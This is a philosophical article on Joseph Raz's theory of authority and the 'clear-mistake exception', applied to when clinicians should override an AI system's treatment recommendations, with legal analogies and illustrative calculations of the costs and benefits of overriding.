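# The clear-mistake exception and human override of AI recommendations

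## Raz's theory of authority and the problem of mistaken directives

The clear-mistake exception is a proposed limit on obedience to authority. It lets a person who normally does well to follow someone else's instructions depart from one when they can see that it is wrong without redoing the reasoning behind it. The idea goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1939–2022), who distinguished such clear mistakes from great mistakes, which may be very large yet not apparent to the person being instructed. Raz had mainly laws and officials in mind, but the question of when to depart from instructions now also arises when an AI system gives people less reliable than itself recommendations about what to do or believe in a particular case.

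Suppose a clinician has to choose an antibiotic for a patient with a serious infection. The hospital's AI system recommends one drug at a reduced dose, but from the same chart and laboratory results, she would have chosen another. She knows that the system has picked the better treatment more often than she has over the hospital's past cases. If she goes with her own choice, she makes an override, which is a human decision to act against an AI system's recommendation. She may be right this time. But their records can differ only on cases where they disagreed, so the system must have been right more often than she was in those cases.

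Raz worked on the underlying question for about fifty years. In his British Academy memoir, *Joseph Raz*, Finnis singles out *Practical Reason and Norms* and *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) as Raz's influential early books. *The Morality of Freedom* contains the theory of authority that most later writers argue with. Many readers found the theory implausibly thin. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz modified parts of it and defended the rest.

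### Reasons that exclude other reasons

The theory starts from reasons for action, which are facts that count for or against doing something. A patient's penicillin allergy is a reason against penicillin even if nobody has noticed it. On the ordinary picture, people decide what to do by weighing the reasons on each side and acting on the weightier ones. Raz thought this left out a common kind of reason, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. According to Moore's *Requiem for a Concept*, Raz later described the widespread use of exclusionary reasons as the only novel thesis in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975).

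One of Raz's examples is an investor named Ann, whose case *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (Himma, 2024) discusses at length. A friend brings her a complicated investment, and the offer lapses at midnight. Ann has had a long and upsetting day and does not trust herself to judge whether the deal is good, so she turns it down. She has no view on whether the reasons against investing are stronger than the reasons for it. Her tiredness has no bearing on the quality of the investment, and it would be just as good a reason for refusing if the investment were excellent.

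Many philosophers reject this analysis. Himma argues that ordinary reasons can do everything exclusionary reasons do, and that Ann's refusal makes just as much sense if she simply weighed her reasons in the normal way. Emran Mian and Stephen Perry, whom he cites, think that Raz described ordinary reasons heavy enough to outweigh the rest. Noam Gur accepts the concept but denies that anyone should exclude valid reasons completely. In practice, a clinician who gives the system's recommendation great weight will nearly always prescribe the same thing as one who lets it exclude her own view. Their decisions differ when the clinician's own reasons seem strong enough to outweigh the recommendation, and those are the cases in which she is tempted to override it.

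### The three theses

Raz thought that an authority earns its standing by being useful to the people under it, a view he called the service conception. It has three parts, which the example of an arbitrator illustrates. When two people cannot settle a dispute and agree to let an arbitrator decide it, the arbitrator's decision is a reason for both of them to do as it directs. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to...*, quotes a passage in which Raz says that this reason replaces the reasons on which it depends and is not simply added to them.

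Suppose a buyer and a seller disagree over who should bear the loss of a spoiled shipment priced at £1,000. The seller packed the crates badly, and the buyer left them out in the rain. An arbitrator weighs both facts and orders the buyer to pay £600. That order is a directive, an instruction that its issuer presents as settling what the recipient should do.

The first part of the theory, the dependence thesis, concerns how the arbitrator should reach that figure. Authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct and that bear on what those people should do in the circumstances. The packing and the rain are such reasons, but the arbitrator's friendship with the seller is not. Software may not meet this condition. In the slides *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr applies Raz's theses to algorithmic decision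 tools and raises the question of what developers have trained a system to optimise, along with the problems of biased training data and spurious correlations. A system that had learned to predict which antibiotic past doctors prescribed might be very accurate, but its predictions would be about something other than what the clinician has reason to care about.

Raz's normal justification thesis, which Quigley (2023) quotes in full in *Against Deference to Authority*, concerns when anyone has authority at all. The normal way to establish that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to them by accepting the first person's directives as binding, and trying to follow them, than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The comparison covers a range of cases and can have different results for different people.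 Raz's example is a pharmacologist who knows enough about drugs that deferring to the law on which ones are safe would lead to worse decisions, but who should defer to it in other areas like everyone else. A hospital system could likewise have a good claim to authority over a first-year doctor but not over a colleague who has studied this one infection for twenty years.

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out further conditions that Raz attached to authority. The independence condition requires that, on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is better than deciding for oneself. Choosing a career might well fail this condition, but choosing an antibiotic for someone else easily meets it, at least for the clinician, though the patient may also have a say. Another condition is that people must be able to know who has authority over them, because a person who picks guides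 haphazardly will not reliably gain by following them. Kirby finds support in Raz's writings both for and against requiring a subject to believe that the authority is legitimate. To know whether an AI has authority, a clinician needs evidence, such as its track record on patients like hers.

The preemption thesis creates the problem of mistaken directives in Raz's theory. According to the thesis, when a legitimate authority requires an action, that requirement is a reason to perform it. This reason excludes and replaces some of the subject's other reasons, so the subject does not weigh it alongside them.

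Raz argues that a directive should replace the reasons it is based on, rather than be added to them, because adding it counts some reasons twice. The arbitrator had already reduced the price for the bad packing. If the buyer treats the £600 award as one reason among others, then decides that £500 would be fairer because the packing was poor, the buyer deducts for the packing twice. The clinician can make the same mistake. Suppose the system recommends a reduced dose because the patient's kidneys are weak. If the clinician then reduces it further for the same reason, the patient gets too little of the drug, even though every fact the clinician relied on is true.

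This argument applies only to reasons that the directive already reflects. If the patient mentioned an hour ago that he had stopped taking another medicine, and nobody entered it in the chart, relying on that fact does not count it twice. A directive also doesn't have to exclude every competing reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a workplace manager whose instruction preempts an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. The double-counting argument also cannot explain why anyone should follow an arbitrator who weighed the right facts badly. To explain that, Raz has to rely on the normal justification thesis and the claim that the parties would do worse over time if they weighed the facts themselves.

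Quigley points out that exclusion allows subjects to consider the reasons for disobeying a directive as long as they do not act on them. It also seems to follow that they need not consider these reasons, since doing so does not change how they act on the directive. Considering them may still be useful later, because the clinician can work through the case that evening, find that she still disagrees, and report this to whoever maintains the system. Kirby notes Raz's clarification that subjects may still rely on their own reasons for doing what the directive requires. The thesis therefore constrains the clinician only when her own reasoning goes against the recommendation.

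### Authority over action and authority over belief

Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority from practical authority. Experts often have only theoretical authority, which means that their judgement is a reason to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a doctor's diagnosis. A practical authority, such as an arbitrator, issues directives, which are reasons to act. In Raz's theory, practical authority also imposes duties. Kirby explains that a command creates both a reason to do the act and an exclusionary reason against acting on contrary considerations, and for Raz a duty consists of that combination. A diagnosis by itself imposes no duty. However, Quigley reads Raz as holding that theoretical authorities create preemptive reasons on the same basis as practical ones, so a patient who accepts a specialist's diagnosis lets it replace his own reading of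 the symptoms instead of compromising between the two.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI output can be more than advice. Himma, in *The Nature of Authority* (2024), holds that authoritative tellings come from personal beings, which would exclude software, however accurate. Cyr argues that for some decisions it matters less that they are right than that a responsible moral agent made them. Raz's theory also gives a reason to class most recommendations as advice. Quigley argues that a state which could not coordinate its citizens would be a merely theoretical authority, and a recommendation about one patient's antibiotic usually coordinates nobody. In a passage Kirby quotes, Raz likens following an authority to taking advice and using technical devices, in that people use their own judgement to pick a guide in each case. The label makes little difference to the clinician. She has to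 decide whether to comply with the recommendation if it is a directive, or whether to believe it if it is only evidence about which drug is best, and in the second case she still has to prescribe something. Either way, once she knows that the system is more reliable than she is, she needs a justification for going against it.

### The problem of mistaken directives

A system that is right more often than the clinician is still sometimes wrong. Raz accepted this about authorities in general. In a line that Quigley quotes, he wrote, "Even legitimate authorities make mistakes," and he added that people should still conform with the directive in such cases. This is because people benefit from following the better judge across all cases, including those where they disagree. Someone who follows only the directives she already agrees with gets none of that benefit.

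Checking each recommendation first would not keep the gain and avoid the errors, because the check depends on the clinician's own judgement. To check this one, she has to go through the allergy history, kidney function and culture results and decide which drug is right, and on the record her judgement about that is worse than the system's. If she agrees with the recommendation, the check has taken time and changed nothing, and if she disagrees, the less reliable of the two decides who is right. Quigley similarly argues that exclusionary reasons in law are meant to stop people from deciding case by case whether a given law deserves their obedience.

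Redefining authority so that mistaken directives have none does not help either. The clinician would again have to check whether a recommendation was mistaken before she knew whether to defer to it. Quigley rejects a version of this reply, arguing that it trivialises authority.

The remaining policy is never to check, which secures the full benefit of the system's better record. But a clinician following it would also give an adult dose to a newborn because somebody had typed the weight into the wrong field, or give penicillin to a patient whose wristband warns of a penicillin allergy. Neither error takes special expertise to see. A clinician who sees it and complies anyway is knowingly making a mistake, and Quigley finds this hard to reconcile with a theory that justifies authority solely on the ground that it helps people do what they have most reason to do. The system's good average does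 not justify the newborn's overdose, since the average already includes cases like it and would be higher without them.

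## What Raz says about clear mistakes and great mistakes

Raz discusses mistaken directives in the third chapter of *The Morality of Freedom*. The passage is about a page long and had appeared a year earlier in his article *Authority and Justification* (1985). He is responding to an objection to preemption. The objection is that a directive does not bind anyone if it is wrong enough, and then people have to look into the reasons behind it after all.

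Raz replies with an example from arithmetic. Someone adds about thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gives a whole number as the total. Anyone who looks down the column can see that this is wrong without adding anything, yet the total may be off by less than one. Another total could be off by several thousand and look ordinary, and the only way to find that mistake would be to do the sum again.

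A mistake can be clear, great, both or neither. The whole-number total is a clear mistake, and the total that is off by thousands is a great one.

All four combinations can turn up in drug dosing. Take gentamicin, an antibiotic that can permanently damage a patient's hearing and kidneys if too much of it builds up in the blood. Suppose a hospital gives adults 5 mg per kilogram of body weight and rounds every dose to the nearest 10 mg. A patient who weighs 70 kg and has healthy kidneys should then get 350 mg. The hospital's AI system could go wrong in these ways:

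| | Small mistake | Great mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | It recommends 352 mg. Every rounded dose ends in a zero, so this one is wrong. | It recommends 3,500 mg. Doctors do not give adults several grams of this drug at once. |
| Unclear | It recommends 350 mg, but a slightly more accurate estimate of the patient's weight would have led to 340 mg. | It recommends 350 mg for a bedridden patient with failing kidneys. He has lost so much muscle that the usual blood test looks normal, and the system has greatly overestimated how fast his body will clear the drug. |

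The bedridden patient is in danger, but the number 350 would not look wrong to the clinician. She could find the mistake by estimating his kidney function herself and allowing for the lost muscle, but the system was supposed to do that reasoning for her. She would also have to repeat it for every patient, since she has no sign that this one is different. The 352 mg dose is clearly wrong but harmless. So a clinician who overrides only clear mistakes will miss some dangerous errors while correcting some trivial ones.

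### What Raz leaves open

Raz says he is expressing no opinion on whether a directive loses its force when it is clearly wrong, though people often summarise him as exempting mistakes that are both clear and great from the duty to obey. He argues that even if legitimate authority had this limit, directives could still mediate between people and the underlying reasons, because people can see that something is clearly wrong without going through those reasons. The size of the mistake plays no part in this argument, so any exception for clear mistakes would cover 352 mg as well as 3,500 mg.

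He does take a position on significant mistakes that are not clear. These do not, in general, cancel an authority's power to bind.

Some readers think Raz is more opposed to the exception than his words commit him to being. *Lack of Authority*, a chapter in a book on law and practical reasons by Gur (2018), examines the suggestion that clearly wrong directives are not binding and finds Raz disinclined to accept it. Raz's later remark that people should conform even when a legitimate authority errs also suggests this, since he attaches no exception to it there. But that is a general remark about fallible authorities, and it is hard to know whether he had absurd directives in mind. Anyone who wants to defend a policy of overriding clear mistakes can cite Raz for the view that it is compatible with preemption, but has to argue independently that it is right.

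An exception for great mistakes as such would defeat preemption. In the long sum, suppose the official total is 41,210 and a sceptic who has added the column herself gets 48,210. Somebody has made a great mistake, but she can't tell who from the gap of 7,000. She has to add the numbers again, more carefully, and if she was the worse adder to begin with, her second attempt also deserves less trust than the official figure. Because a total can be badly wrong without looking wrong, she would have to do this for every total she received, and so would no longer be relying on anybody else's arithmetic. The clinician would be in the same position if she were free to override the system whenever it was far off, since she could only judge that by comparing its dose with the one she worked out herself.

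Raz's theory allows a clinician to work out the dose herself, as long as she does not act on the result. *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory* (Perry 1989) recounts Raz's example of a soldier who disregards an order he thinks unjustified and turns out to be right on the merits. Raz expects the superior officer to have mixed feelings, because the soldier did what the reasons favoured but was wrong to act on his own assessment of them. The same could be true of a clinician who recalculated the bedridden patient's dose and got it right. She would have saved his hearing by a method that, used as a policy, harms more patients than it helps, at least if the system really is the better judge of such cases.

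### Can anyone see a clear mistake without weighing reasons?

Raz's conditional claim depends on people being able to recognise some errors without using the reasons that the directive has replaced. Gur doubts that they can recognise the limits of authority this way in the moral cases that matter most to him. He argues that even competent authorities will sometimes direct people to do wrong, and that even good rules will sometimes have terrible applications. In some of these cases the wrong is so grave and obvious that a decent person must refuse. Nobody can list all such cases in advance. A defender of Raz can say that authority does not extend to them, but Gur replies that people can tell whether a particular case is one of them only by weighing the reasons for and against complying, which preemption was supposed to stop them from doing.

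This seems right about gravity. How grave a wrong is depends on the strength of the reasons for and against it, so an exception for grave wrongs has the same problem as an exception for great mistakes. The argument is less convincing about clarity alone. Someone can reject the whole-number total without weighing anything, because she has noticed that it lacks a feature any correct answer must have. The same is true of rejecting the dose that does not end in a zero, or an instruction to give a drug by a route for which no preparation of it exists.

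The 3,500 mg dose is harder to classify. The clinician recognises the mistake at once because she knows the drug's usual range, but the danger of exceeding that range is surely one of the reasons the system should have considered. If she relies on it, she is acting on a reason that the recommendation was meant to replace. Raz could answer that his argument requires only that she not go through the whole case, and she has used one fact from it without comparing the risk of deafness with the risk of untreated infection. But the boundary is not sharp. A dose of 600 mg would also look high to her, and she would have to start weighing those risks to decide whether it was too high for this patient.

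The exception could also work in two ways, which Gur treats as separate replies to his challenge. A clearly wrong directive might have no authority, or it might keep its authority without excluding every reason against it. If the 3,500 mg recommendation has no authority, the clinician can reopen the whole case, including the choice of gentamicin. If it keeps its authority but does not exclude the objection to the dose, she should correct the dose and keep the drug. The narrower reading probably suits a misplaced decimal point, which is little reason to doubt the choice of drug. But if the number suggests that the system has mixed up two patients, she has no reason to trust any of the recommendation.

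### Other limits on authority

Raz discusses several further grounds for disregarding a directive, which are easily confused with clear mistakes. In his arbitrator example, the parties may ignore the award if the arbitrator took a bribe or was drunk while considering the case. They need not show that the award was wrong. Even if a drunken arbitrator names the right figure, it doesn't bind them, because they agreed to be bound by someone's judgement and did not get it. A clinician has a similar ground for setting a recommendation aside if she learns that the system lost its connection to the laboratory halfway through and filled in the missing results. The recommendation may still be correct, but the way it was produced was faulty.

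The parties may also ignore the award if new evidence of great importance turns up, even if the arbitrator judged soberly and well on what was available. But Raz does not let them go back to the reasons they could have relied on before the decision. The patient who mentioned stopping another medicine, a change nobody had entered in the chart, supplies such evidence if the medicine matters enough. A clinician who merely thinks that the system gave too little weight to something already in the chart has no new evidence, however strongly she feels.

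Jurisdiction matters more to the structure of Raz's theory than any of these. He observes that most authorities have limited powers, and that their decisions are void if they are mistaken about the facts that set those limits, although people may still have to take account of others who innocently relied on those decisions. A directive is still binding if it contains other kinds of mistake. Raz admits that preemption would be pointless if most mistakes were jurisdictional, or if people usually found it hard to tell which ones were. Suppose a hospital has tested its system only on adults and somebody uses it for a six-year-old. The recommended dose may look sensible, and may even be correct, but the clinician's reason to defer was the system's record with adults. She can tell from the child's date of birth that this record doesn't cover the case.

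Raz also allows that a directive may lack authority in emergencies and where it would violate fundamental rights. In these cases the directive may still be a good solution to the problem its issuer was addressing, but something outside that problem has come up. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains that an exclusionary reason defeats even very weighty reasons within its scope but does not exclude even trifling ones outside it. For example, if a patient who is competent to refuse an antibiotic has refused it, the clinician may not give it to him, however accurate the system that recommended it. This is so even though she hasn't found a mistake about which drug would work best.

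A clear mistake differs from all of these because it concerns what the directive tells people to do, within the issuer's proper field, after a decision made in the proper way on the evidence available. This fits awkwardly with Raz's idea that authoritative reasons are content-independent. Placani illustrates that idea with the board of a yacht club that bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The members have reason to comply because the club runs better if the board manages it, and they would have had the same reason to comply with a rule that permitted the toys. If a rule's content makes no difference to its force, it is puzzling that absurd content should cancel that force. But in the passage that Placani quotes, Raz says that a person's say-so is a reason for any number of actions "within certain limits". Suppose the board posted a speed limit of 400 knots where it meant 4. The members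 could see that the board could not have meant this without knowing how it had reached its decision, and they could ignore the sign without reducing the board's power to choose between 4 knots and 5.

### Knowing where authority ends

In *The Problem of Authority*, published twenty years after the book, Raz spelled out the condition that people must be able to know who has authority over them. Quigley finds this condition already implicit in the earlier theory. Placani calls it the knowability condition and takes it to require that people be able to form reliable beliefs that an authority is legitimate. By the same logic, they must be able to tell how far its legitimacy extends. A limit that nobody could detect could not guide anyone, since people would either obey on both sides of it or disobey on both sides.

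An exception for great mistakes fails this test. If the system's authority did not cover the bedridden patient's case, the clinician could not have known this when she signed the prescription. An exception for clear mistakes does better, because somebody can by definition recognise such a mistake as it arises. But the clinician cannot say in advance which recommendations will contain one, and Quigley objects that this returns her to judging case by case.

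Placani doubts that people can often meet the knowability condition even for an authority as a whole. She argues that the normal justification thesis gives people reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not to believe that it is, and that what reason requires may be too vague for people to tell whether following the authority brings them closer to it. Both points apply to AI systems, since a system's track record may come from another hospital and doctors may disagree about which treatment was better. But it is often much easier to know that one recommendation is wrong than whether its source deserves deference in general. Someone with no opinion about how well the system treats infections can still see that 3,500 mg is the wrong dose of gentamicin.

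### Clear to whom?

In the passage about the sum, Raz does not specify who has to be able to recognise the mistake. The omission is easy to miss with arithmetic, since nearly every adult knows that adding a fraction to whole numbers does not give a whole number. With drug doses, recognising a mistake clearly depends on what the reader knows. The ward pharmacist would immediately see that 3,500 mg is wrong, but a medical student in her first week might copy it out, and the patient's daughter, reading the chart, would not know that anything was wrong.

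If a mistake must be clear to everyone, the exception will be safe but cover very little. It would cover a dose that breaks a rounding rule printed on the same page, or a recommendation addressed to the wrong patient, but hardly any mistake that takes medical knowledge to recognize.

The rest of Raz's theory suggests the opposite answer, that the mistake must be clear to the person who has to decide. He assesses authority person by person, which is why his pharmacologist is free of drug regulations that bind her neighbours. Her case is not quite one of clear mistakes, because she is better than the regulators across a whole field. They therefore have no authority over her in that field, even when they are right. A nurse who has given gentamicin a thousand times may be much worse than the system at choosing doses for complex cases and yet notice a misplaced decimal point before anyone else.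 She remains under the system's authority, if it has any, but can still recognise this error.

The problem with making the exception personal is that people can be wrong about what is clear to them. If the dose was correct and only looked absurd, the clinician who overrides it has not found a clear mistake, but she can't tell that from how it looks to her. Raz holds that reasons are facts, but Perry argues that the exclusionary reasons in Raz's theory of authority make most sense as a strategy for people who are uncertain what the facts require. An exception to that strategy has to work for people who are uncertain in the same way. In practice, "override clear mistakes" will therefore mean "override what strikes you as a clear mistake", and its value depends on how often the people using it are right when they think they see one.

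A hospital can avoid some of this by counting a mistake as clear if a competent clinician could recognise it without redoing the system's reasoning. Colleagues can then check an individual's sense of what is obvious against a shared standard, and the hospital can teach newcomers what to look for. But a specialist may immediately see a mistake that a competent clinician would miss, and under a purely general rule she would still have to comply. The hospital therefore probably needs to set the standard by role, so that more mistakes count as clear for a pharmacist than for a student.

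### Clear mistakes in court

Judges have used standards of this kind for much longer than philosophers have. In *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law* (1893), the Harvard law professor James Bradley Thayer argued that a court should strike down a statute only if the legislators had made a mistake about the constitution "so clear that it is not open to rational question." A judge who merely reads the constitution differently should let the statute stand. Thayer borrowed an example from Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge, in which a legislator votes against a bill because he thinks it unconstitutional, later becomes a judge, and upholds the same law even though he still thinks it unconstitutional. Raz's soldier may likewise form his own opinion of his order, so long as he does not act on that opinion.

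Thayer and Raz mean different things by a clear mistake. Thayer's judge hears both sides, reads the precedents and works through the whole constitutional argument before deciding whether any rational person could defend the statute. Clarity for Thayer is a degree of certainty, which the judge may reach at the end of a long inquiry. Raz calls a mistake clear if people can recognise it without the inquiry. An error on the ninetieth page of a mathematical proof may be beyond rational dispute once someone has pointed it out, which would satisfy Thayer. But if finding it meant checking the previous eighty-nine pages, it was never clear in Raz's sense. Thayer's rule protects the legislature from judges who merely disagree with it, but it doesn't reduce the judges' work.

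Other legal tests leave it uncertain whether they concern clear mistakes or great mistakes. Appeal courts in England and Scotland overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if the findings are plainly wrong, a test that goes back to Lord Shaw in the early twentieth century. Lord Shaw did not explain what "plainly" adds to "wrong", and later judges have said little about it.

James Grant has applied Raz's theory to judicial review of administrative decisions, and finds it remarkable that even studies proposing a theory of deference in that field make no reference to Raz. The theory fits the field well. Courts routinely ask whether a public body acted within its powers, which is Raz's jurisdictional limit, and decline to ask whether they would have made the same decision. English courts also have a rule, from the *Wednesbury* case of 1947, against decisions so unreasonable that no reasonable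 authority could have made them. Lord Greene's illustration was a teacher dismissed because she has red hair. A judge can see that this is wrong without reviewing her lessons or comparing her with the other staff, so it is a clear mistake in Raz's sense as well as Thayer's.

The two standards lead to different results when a clinician spends an hour reworking the bedridden patient's dose and becomes certain, on grounds no competent colleague would dispute, that 350 mg is far too much. Thayer's rule allows her to override the recommendation, but an exception limited to Raz's clear mistakes would not, because she found the error only by redoing the system's work.

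## The case for overriding only clear mistakes

The case for overriding only clear mistakes is that people who override more often usually do more harm than good across all cases. The policy will sometimes forbid a clinician to act on an hour's careful work that is right, which seems harsh. But a hospital has to choose its policy before anyone knows which patients the system has got wrong, and the same policy will cover clinicians who spend an hour on a case and become certain of something false.

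### Why not just lean towards the system?

An obvious compromise is for the clinician to use her own judgement but give extra weight to the system's recommendation. Raz considers this approach. Someone could treat the case for the authority's view as, say, 20 per cent stronger than it looks to them, and disobey only if the opposing reasons are still stronger. The clinician would then follow the system if she slightly preferred another drug, but override it if she strongly preferred the other drug.

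Raz thinks she would do better to defer completely to the authority. In a passage that Quigley quotes, Raz argues that when the extra weight leads her to accept the authority's view, she makes mistakes only as often as the authority does. When she still disagrees, she makes them as often as she did before, which is more often than the authority.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about 100 patients. The system is right about 70 of them, the doctor is right about 20, and both are wrong about the other 10. The doctor leans towards the system, so she accepts its recommendation for 60 patients and overrides it for 40. If those 40 are typical of the 100, the system is right about 28 of them and she is right about 8, so her overrides give 20 more patients the wrong treatment than accepting every recommendation would. If she leans further towards the system, she overrides it less often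 and does less harm, but she still does some harm unless she accepts every recommendation.

The argument fails if the 40 are not typical. Her strongest disagreements might also be her most accurate, with her being right about 18 of the 40 and the system about 15. Raz rules this out by assuming she has no other relevant information. Quigley finds the assumption odd, since extra information is what makes people surer of some disagreements than of others. Perry, who calls this kind of partial deference "reweighting", also thinks Raz is not obviously right, but does not contest the point.

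Raz allows for information about whole areas, as with his pharmacologist, but a clear mistake gives the clinician information about a single recommendation. When she reads 3,500 mg, she has strong evidence that the system is wrong this time, even if it is better than she is in every area of medicine. A defender of the exception can therefore accept Raz's argument where the clinician has only weighed the case differently, and reject it where she can see the error. How strong her evidence must be depends on how often the system is wrong.

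### How often an override has to be right

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *e* is the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the clinician objects when the recommendation is wrong.
- *f* is the chance that she objects when the recommendation is right.
- *c* is the chance that her replacement is correct when the recommendation was wrong.

An override helps if the system was wrong, she objected, and her replacement was correct. This happens in a share *e·d·c* of all cases. An override does harm if it is a false objection, meaning that the recommendation was correct, and this happens in a share *(1 − e)·f*. If she replaces one wrong answer with another that is equally bad, nothing changes. Her average gain per case is therefore

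*e·d·c − (1 − e)·f*

and objecting pays only if

*d·c / f > (1 − e) / e*.

The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations for every wrong one. For a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it is 19, so the clinician must be more than 19 times as likely to repair a wrong recommendation as to object to a correct one.

Two hypothetical reviewers each check 1,000 of this system's recommendations, of which 50 are wrong and 950 are right. For simplicity, both always choose the correct answer when they override a wrong recommendation, so *c* is 1. The broad reviewer works through every case herself and overrides whenever she disagrees. She objects to 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of the right ones, so she fixes 30 errors and introduces 95. The hospital ends up with 115 errors instead of the 50 it would have had without her. The narrow reviewer objects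 only when a recommendation looks absurd, which leads her to override 20 per cent of the wrong ones and 0.2 per cent of the right ones. She fixes 10 errors and introduces about 2, which leaves 42.

The broad reviewer does worse than the system even though she finds three times as many errors as the narrow reviewer. Working alone, she would get 88.5 per cent of the cases right, while the system gets 95 per cent right. For anyone who overrides at every disagreement, the formula reduces to their own accuracy minus the system's, which for her is a loss of 6.5 percentage points. As long as the system is more accurate than she is, she can gain from overriding only if she is selective, and for that she needs some way of telling which disagreements come from the system's errors.

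A more accurate system requires her to be more selective. If the reviewers' habits stay the same while the system's error rate changes, they get these results per 1,000 cases:

| System's error rate | Broad reviewer | Narrow reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Fixes 120, spoils 80 | Fixes 40, spoils about 2 |
| 5% | Fixes 30, spoils 95 | Fixes 10, spoils about 2 |
| 1% | Fixes 6, spoils 99 | Fixes 2, spoils about 2 |

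With the worst system, the broad reviewer does slightly better than the narrow one. The broad reviewer stops helping once the system's error rate falls below one in seven. At an error rate of 1 per cent, even the narrow reviewer does as much harm as good. A hospital that buys a better system but keeps the same override policy could turn a useful check into a harmful one, even if its clinicians behave as they did before.

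These rates are invented, and real reviewers' habits would probably not stay fixed. A better system might stop making absurd errors first, which would leave the narrow reviewer with less to catch. The answers she substitutes might also be wrong. If the system has misplaced a decimal point, she can easily guess the dose it should have recommended, but if it has confused two patients, she knows only that this dose is wrong. If she found the correct answer half the time, her overrides would still help at a 5 per cent error rate, fixing 5 errors and spoiling 2 correct answers, but not at 1 per cent, where they would fix 1 and spoil 2.

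Perry lists two features of a typical clear mistake. People can easily notice that something may be wrong, and once they notice, they can be fairly certain that it is. That certainty keeps *f* low, which makes the narrow reviewer useful. But Perry sees no reason in principle why people should always wait until they are certain. If an authority is only moderately better than they are and somewhat erratic, they might do best to stop deferring once they are fairly sure of a mistake. The top row of the table supports him, so the argument for overriding only clear mistakes applies only to systems that are much more accurate than the people using them.

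### When one kind of error costs more

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that following a wrong recommendation does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With the system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the broad reviewer's 30 repairs now prevent 600 units of harm and her 95 false objections cause 95, so she prevents a net 505. The narrow reviewer prevents a net 198, because she misses 20 errors that the broad reviewer catches. The broad reviewer does more good than harm once following a wrong recommendation is a little over three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, and she does better than the narrow reviewer once it is nearly five times as harmful.

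Following a wrong recommendation can do far more harm than needlessly overriding a correct one when the clinician has a safe alternative. Suppose the system recommends penicillin for a patient who may be allergic to it, and another drug works almost as well. Switching drugs needlessly would do the patient very little harm, but taking penicillin could kill him if he is allergic.

High stakes alone do not justify broad review. If the infection is as dangerous as the drug, a false objection can also kill the patient. Both kinds of error are then more serious, but the ratio of their harms stays the same, so the broad reviewer still does more harm than good.

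This differs from the exception for great mistakes, which fails because nobody can see how large a mistake is without redoing the system's reasoning. The clinician can know the stakes of a decision before she reads the recommendation. She knows that a wrong dose of gentamicin is more dangerous than a wrong dose of a vitamin. The hospital could therefore have her recheck kidney function for every bedridden patient before giving gentamicin, even though she can't tell from the number 350 which of those patients the system has put in danger. Raz says something similar in *The Problem of Authority*. Quigley quotes his remark that people inquire further when an issue is important, which Raz applies to finding out whether an authority is legitimate.

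A defender of the narrow policy should accept this amendment, but it has limits. If the system is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the narrow reviewer still gains more than the broad reviewer, 38 units compared with 21, even when following a wrong recommendation does 20 times as much harm. The system's designers may also have already allowed for the difference in harm by making it recommend lower doses of drugs that are dangerous in excess. Its remaining errors would then mostly be the less harmful kind, and a clinician who was more cautious still would be allowing for the same danger twice.

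### The time that checking takes

Reviewers spend time on every case they check, including the 950 with no error to find. If the broad reviewer spends ten minutes on each case, she needs about 167 hours for 1,000 cases. If the narrow reviewer spends ten seconds on each, looking only for something absurd, she needs less than three hours. If all errors are equally serious, the broad reviewer adds 65 errors in a month of work, while the narrow reviewer removes 8 in a morning.

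Even where the stakes favour the broad reviewer, she spends about eight hours for each of the 20 errors she catches that the narrow reviewer misses. That may well be worth it to save someone's hearing, but other patients also need those hours. Saving effort is also part of Raz's own defence of rules. As Perry reports, he thinks a person can be justified in following a rule adopted in advance because it spares them from reassessing the reasons every time.

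Spotting a clear mistake also takes some knowledge, such as the usual range for gentamicin. But the narrow reviewer learned that once and can apply it to the next patient with almost no effort. When her overrides do as much harm as good, as with the system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, even ten seconds a case is a reason for her to stop checking.

### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl described much the same exception about thirty years before Raz, in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl compared the predictions of clinicians and statistical formulas when both had the same data about a person and there were only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend if paroled (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*). He found that the formula was seldom worse and often much better.

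Later reviews supported his conclusion. Recht reports that Grove and colleagues (2000) compared the two methods on 136 predictions. The formula was better by about five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of them, and the clinicians were better by that much in fewer than 6 per cent. In a second review, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), 52 per cent of 48 predictions favoured the formula and 10 per cent favoured the clinicians. So people are often less reliable than the system advising them, and this was true long before modern AI.

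Meehl's exception concerns a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays. An actuarial table would predict that he will go this Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home. They can see that the table is wrong without recalculating his habits. The broken leg is closer to what Raz calls new evidence, because the table contains nothing about legs, whereas the clinician can see from the recommendation itself that 3,500 mg is wrong. The two cases are alike for the purposes of the formula. Both kinds are rare, so a person who acts on them corrects few errors, but almost never rejects a correct answer.

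Recht explains why people need something like a broken leg to beat a good formula. Suppose 100 patients have identical charts, and drug A would cure 80 of them while drug B would cure only the other 20. A formula that always picks A cures 80. A clinician with the same charts who picks B for 20 patients on a hunch will, on average, cure 64 of the 80 she gives A and 4 of the 20 she gives B, or 68 in total. This result holds only if she has the same data as the formula, much as Raz's argument against leaning holds only if there is no other relevant information. She can beat the formula only if she knows something the charts leave out, or if the formula uses them poorly.

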